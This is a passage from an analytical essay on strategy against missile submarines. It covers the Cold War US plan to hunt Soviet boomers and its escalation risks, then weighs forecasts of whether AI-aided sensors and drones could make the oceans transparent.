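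Stefanick also saw a "major paradox" in the strategy. Its supporters expected the loss of missile submarines to alarm Moscow enough to make it end the war, but not enough to make it use nuclear weapons. Dismukes half-conceded the point in a footnote. If the submarines mattered less to Moscow than he believed, he wrote, attacking them would bring neither leverage nor danger. This implies that attacks that brought more leverage would also bring more danger.

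### What Soviet behaviour shows

Nobody tried the strategy in war, so the evidence consists of what the Soviet Union expected and how it prepared. It almost certainly expected an attack on its missile submarines. Among the American statements Perse surveyed, the clearest denials came from the Carter administration, in two reports to Congress on arms control. In the first, the administration stated that US policy was not to develop the ability to attack missile submarines, but in the second it ruled out only a disarming first strike on them. The Reagan administration soon dropped even that assurance, and Perse doubts that Moscow had believed the denials. Herrick (1979) found evidence in Soviet military writings that protecting missile submarines was a distinct task of the Soviet navy.

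Watkins's announcement therefore probably did not shock Moscow, so the announcement itself was probably not reckless. Carrying out the plan could still have been, because a navy that expects an attack may have planned a nuclear response. Ball expected the Soviet navy to use nuclear weapons fairly early in any major battle, because its ships were less able than American ones to sustain a long conventional fight. He inferred this from the navy's ships and weapons, not from Soviet war plans.

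In peacetime the Soviet response was costly but defensive. The navy kept much of its strength near home, equipped missile submarines to operate under the ice, and practised getting them to sea within 48 hours. By the mid-1980s Moscow also seemed to be adding mobile land-based missiles, which could take over part of the submarines' role as a reserve. It took these steps even though the United States may never have been capable of a disarming strike. A state can change what it builds and where it sends its ships even if the threat is only to part of its force, or exists mainly in its own fears. The dangers that Ball described did not depend on a disarming strike either, since a few sinkings or one misunderstood explosion could have been enough to set them off.

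### Sanctuaries and other restraints

Some advocates of arms control proposed submarine sanctuaries, areas of sea that each side would agree to keep free of its anti-submarine forces. The US Navy disagreed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, then its head, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviets must understand that "in war there will be no sanctuaries for their forces". A sanctuary would have removed the pressure on Moscow to fire its missiles early, but it would have freed the ships and submarines guarding the bastions for other work. Checking compliance would have been very difficult, because attack submarines are built to enter such waters unnoticed.

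Ball preferred to limit how quickly American forces moved forward and what they could attack, so that leaders would have pauses to reconsider. He also wanted to remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships. He argued that this would have suited the United States because its navy was superior in a conventional war. Both navies had begun to cut back these weapons by 1990, and the American stock had fallen from about 3,645 in 1988 to about 2,500.

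Other forms of arms control could make the problem worse. Ball estimated that START, the treaty then being negotiated to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, would cut the Soviet Pacific Fleet from 26 missile submarines to about seven, only one of which would normally be at sea. The United States would then have about four attack submarines for each of the seven, up from roughly one. Ball suggested spreading the permitted warheads over a larger number of smaller submarines.

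The mission continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2020 the US Navy had indicated that it might use its submarines to "deny the bastions" to Russia. Dismukes, who had defended such a campaign in 1987, now argued that failure would be "far better than success". He argued that success would almost certainly lead Russia to use nuclear weapons against American submarines, and the United States no longer had similar weapons to respond with at sea. Success could also cause severe radioactive pollution, and it would expose American cities to nuclear attack for no clear purpose.

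This was less of a reversal than it seems. In 1987 he had supported the campaign only as an alternative to using nuclear weapons first if NATO was losing on land, and had written that the campaign would not be especially desirable if the West had the stronger conventional forces. In 2020 he wanted the navy to seek the president's approval for a policy of leaving Russian missile submarines alone in almost all circumstances, and to change its exercises to match. The navy still practised firing torpedoes under the Arctic ice, where the only possible targets were Russian submarines, and he thought Russian planners would judge American intentions by those exercises.

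## Could AI make the oceans transparent?

The American hunters of the 1980s could not hear far enough, or be in enough places, to be sure of finding every Soviet missile submarine at once. AI might help with both problems by picking out fainter sonar signals and steering drones that cost far less than attack submarines. It might also speed up research into new kinds of sensor. Some forecasters expect a transparent ocean in the 2030s, while others see no serious threat to missile submarines for decades.

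### The case for transparency

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic forecast. Its nine researchers, most of them at the Australian National University, asked whether science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. They broke the question into ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and the ability to join many sensors into one system. They gave each issue two possible outcomes, starting at 50% each, and then judged how strongly one issue would affect another. For example, they judged that sufficient progress in batteries would make it 75% likely that drones would be good enough for a dense network of sensors, and that sufficient progress in computing would make it 90% likely. They also took evidence from sixteen publications, weighted by reliability. They combined the judgments and evidence using subjective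 logic, a form of probability theory that also tracks how uncertain each probability is.

The result was an 80% chance of transparent oceans. The chance fell to 71% without the favourable geography that Western navies enjoy, rose to 88% without progress in hiding submarines, and was 83% with neither.

These numbers come from a model that organises the team's opinions. Williams, a member of the team, calls it "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* Only one issue in the model, better hiding, counts against transparency, and the team gave it a weaker effect on the answer (75%) than the two issues that count directly in favour (90% each). Some of the evidence is thin, such as the study of shark DNA in seawater that the team cited as a reason to think it 90% likely that new sensors will detect quiet submarines. The team also defined a transparent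 ocean as one in which sensors can detect a submarine, but detection is only one step of the hunt. The model has no separate issue for false alarms, cost, or an enemy who attacks the sensors.

In 2025, David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, suggested an earlier date. He thinks that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. A satellite might detect a ripple, an undersea internet cable might register a pressure wave in its optical fibres, and a swarm of robot boats might pick up a faint sound. Each clue means little alone, but AI could combine them into a confident detection and predict where the submarine would go next. The US Navy's robot ship *Sea Hunter* has already shown that it can track a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. Stupples concedes that the full vision is still technically ambitious,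 because the ocean distorts signals in complicated ways.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that submarines have been safe mainly because finding them is expensive. A country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the engineering behind satellites and drones, which might make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. It could then afford a dense constellation of satellites, some using radar to look for wakes and others using lidar, which sends laser pulses into the water. Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to keep track of them. A rival without the same AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

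Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. Research and overheads account for roughly half to two thirds of spending at two American launch companies. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a half and a third of their present level. For a tenfold saving, the cost of making and launching the product would also have to fall by at least two thirds. Pimpale replies that much of that cost is office work too, hidden in the price of components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

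### Which sensors could improve

Sanchez (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. Sanchez examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and that the gain is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Stefanick gives reasons to doubt the other sensors. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, and existing instruments detect it at about 1 km. Stupples hopes that quantum magnetometers will reach tens of kilometres, but at 20 km the field is 8,000 times weaker than at 1 km, and decoys could easily fool an instrument that sensitive. Radar can reveal the wake of a fast, shallow submarine in calm weather, but missile submarines patrol slowly and deep. Lidar cannot penetrate cloud, which typically covers 50 to 80% of the Taiwan Strait. A lidar satellite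 would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass, and any other object 10 metres across would produce a false contact.

Sensors can be useful in combination even if none is reliable alone, so these weaknesses do not refute Stupples outright. But each sensor has to provide some information about a slow, deep submarine. One that hardly ever responds to such a target will mostly add false alarms.

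### What AI adds to listening

AI can learn from recordings to distinguish a submarine's sounds from those of ships and marine life. The US Navy tested such a system, Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, near Hawaii in July 2026, using sonobuoys dropped by helicopters. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports the company's claims that a crew can monitor eight sonobuoys at once, twice as many as before, and that operators can retrain the system on a new sound in under five minutes. This is an advance on the Cold War, when operators had to know beforehand which frequencies to check, but the company's figures don't cover detection range.

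Someone also has to record and label a new sound before the system can learn it, and a navy has few chances to record a rival's newest missile submarine on a quiet patrol. Stefanick reports that neural networks can beat older classifiers when they have enough data, and that they work best when combined with ocean physics. The networks' performance still drops as the signal gets fainter, and no comprehensive study has tested how well they work as the sea changes from one place or season to another.

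AI could also help to combine raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a target is present. Normally each sensor applies its own threshold and discards any sound below it. A computer that receives all the data can instead test whether many faint traces fit the path of one moving submarine, a method called track-before-detect. Suppose nine sensors each receive a signal with an index of 1 in Forrest's model, and the noise at each is independent. At a false alarm rate of one in 740, a single sensor would detect the signal about 2% of the time. Together the nine have an index of 9 and would detect it half the time at the same false alarm rate.

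This puts a heavy load on communications, because raw data is many orders of magnitude larger than a contact report. A drone without a cable has to send it slowly as sound, which can give the drone away, or come up to use radio. Seabed arrays cabled to shore can share data much more easily, so this method works best near a navy's own or its allies' coasts.

### How much farther sonar would have to hear

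In the earlier search example, ten attack submarines with a detection range of 10 km needed about 187 days (rounded to 180 above) for a 95% chance of finding any given missile submarine. Search time is inversely proportional to detection range, so doubling the range cuts it to about 94 days, and a tenfold increase cuts it to about 19. To reach the same 95% chance in one day, the hunters would have to search about 190 times faster, for example with ten times the range and 19 times as many vessels. They would still have to track each submarine they found until they had found the last one, but for hours rather than months.

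In the simplest case, sound spreads out evenly in all directions, like the surface of a growing sphere. Its intensity then falls with the square of the distance r, and the transmission loss in decibels is

TL = 20 log₁₀ r

Doubling the range adds 6 decibels of loss, and increasing it tenfold adds 20. By Forrest's index, the hunter could make up 6 decibels by listening 16 times as long, but making up 20 would take 10,000 times as long. Pooling 16 or 10,000 sensors would give the same gains if all of them picked up the submarine equally well.

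A gain of 6 decibels from better software and pooled data therefore seems achievable in places, but a gain of 20 would be extraordinary. Conditions at sea can also offset such gains. Stefanick cites measurements showing that noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases, which would cancel a 6-decibel gain in about six years. He adds that shallow water usually weakens sound more than deep water does.

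### Following what the sensors find

A more sensitive system also picks up more ships, sea life and decoys. Stefanick points out that once these false alarms become dense enough, tracking software can fail to follow real targets even with unlimited computing power. Solving this problem requires better data, from more sensors or more reliable ones.

Drones are the obvious way to get more sensors. Stefanick estimates how many it would take to trail missile submarines secretly across 10 million square km of open ocean. A drone cannot store enough energy to follow a submarine for a whole patrol, so it has to hand over to another, and nobody knows in advance where. If drones can signal to each other over 10 km, one has to be waiting in every 10-by-10 km square, which means 100,000 drones. Many more would be under repair or travelling to or from the area.

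The number falls with the square of the signalling distance, so a 20 km link would require only 25,000. But Stefanick considers even 10 km generous, because a signal that carries that far could alert the submarine. A drone with a small nuclear reactor would not need to hand over so often, but making it quiet would push its size and cost towards those of an attack submarine. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that cheap drones have to be small, with little power. For comparison, the US Navy's oceanographers aim to deploy more than 50 underwater gliders worldwide to collect data for ocean forecasts, according to Strachan's *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (2026).

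### How AI helps the hider

Defenders can use the same tools, and Stefanick expects them to benefit more. In its own bastion, a navy can record background noise continuously and knows where its own vessels are. It can recharge drones near shore and use active sonar without worrying about revealing itself.

In the earlier bastion example, the defenders' sweep rate was three times the hunter's, so they had a three in four chance of making the first detection. If AI doubles both sides' detection range, the search takes half as long but that chance stays the same. If only the defenders' range doubles, their chance rises to six in seven. If only the hunter's range doubles, it falls to three in five, and a tenfold gain for the hunter alone would reduce it to less than one in four. Much of the disagreement between Stefanick and Pimpale is about how evenly countries will improve. Stefanick expects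 the United States, China and Russia to improve in parallel, while Pimpale imagines one country pulling far ahead.

AI can also help with deception. A Russian design bureau advertises the Surrogat, an underwater drone with a range of 1,400 km that can imitate a submarine. Generative AI could make its false sounds more convincing, although Stefanick expects only a modest improvement because simple recordings already work. AI may also help designers make submarines quieter, but this will take longer. Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* describes plans to use AI in designing an attack submarine that the US Navy would not start buying until 2040.

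### Whose submarines, and where

Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, argues that whether submarines can stay hidden depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where. The Miyako Strait, the main passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. Stefanick reproduces Chinese estimates that a large seabed array there could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 km. Spanning the strait would take two arrays at the longer range and 25 at the shorter. A rich country could afford either, and better processing would reduce the number needed. But a Chinese missile submarine that stays in its bastion never has to cross the strait, and American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

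Bradbury and colleagues expect geography to matter less by the 2050s, but their results give this little support. Favourable geography changes their headline probability by nine percentage points, slightly more than progress in hiding submarines does.

Britain and France are more exposed because each normally keeps only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker has to find just that one. In the earlier examples, the 77% chance of finding all five submarines becomes 95% for a single one, and the 59% chance of trailing all five at a given moment becomes 90%. The attacker can also concentrate its forces outside one base and keep trying, patrol after patrol, until it succeeds. If it had a one-in-ten chance of beginning to trail the submarine on each patrol, it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 patrols. Neither country has mobile land-based missiles to fall back on.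 France also has nuclear weapons on aircraft, but all of Britain's are on submarines.

Finding the one missile submarine Britain has at sea would be hard. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as a sign of how hard modern submarines are to detect even at close quarters. If the submarine could be anywhere in 10 million square km, ten attack submarines that could each detect it at 10 km would need more than 20 months for a 95% chance of finding it. A tenfold increase in detection range would cut that to about two months, short enough to fit within a long patrol. Detection technology could therefore threaten the British deterrent well before it threatened the American one.

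### What navies are building

China has shown the most ambition in public. It paraded two types of extra-large underwater drone in September 2025 and is mapping large areas of the western Pacific seabed, according to *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026). Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that outsiders cannot know whether the drones are operational. Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer network for tracking submarines across several seas. An earlier Chinese plan, announced in 2017, provided about $300 million for sensors in the South and East China Seas, where they could also protect China's own missile submarines.

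Western projects are scattered. The Royal Navy is experimenting with uncrewed vessels, including through its Cetus project. *SEA’s acoustic comms prediction software makes AUKUS Maritime Big Play debut* (Felstead, 2026) describes British software that predicts how well underwater messages will get through. Its maker planned to demonstrate it at an exercise with Australia and the United States in October 2026. Norway, a NATO member, has modern sensors in the Norwegian Sea. Stefanick cites a 2021 report that someone had cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea network, which shows that such networks are vulnerable.

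### How soon could this change?

Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. AI could shorten these timelines by speeding up research. If undersea sensing advanced twice as fast, 20 years of progress would take ten.

In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine progress accelerating tenfold by 2030. The next decade would then bring a century's worth of progress before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed. This is a thought experiment, and sensing research is slower than software research because engineers have to build instruments and test them at sea in different seasons. If AI made half of a 20-year programme ten times faster but not the other half, the programme would still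 take 11 years.

Faster research cannot remove physical limits, but it could reveal a physical effect that nobody has yet thought to use for detecting submarines. The sceptics' physical arguments are therefore stronger than their forecasts of how long the oceans will stay opaque. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) is more careful about timing, concluding that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now".

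Pimpale raises a different problem, which is that a country needs time to build and deploy what its AI designs. He says the United States will launch the first satellite of its planned radar constellation in 2028. Boeing's Orca, an extra-large underwater drone, is about five years late, and O'Connor reports that another American design, the Manta Ray, is about a decade from service. Jones says the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater drones, but that this could change quickly. AI might shorten such delays, but factories would still have to produce the drones and crews would have to maintain them at sea.

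Stefanick expects any ocean-wide tracking system to be highly visible, which would give the other side time to prepare decoys and jamming. Pimpale also expects a threatened country to build more submarines and missiles, seek a treaty or try to sabotage its rival's AI. His scenario therefore requires an AI lead that is large enough to speed up construction as well as design and that lasts until the tracking network is working.
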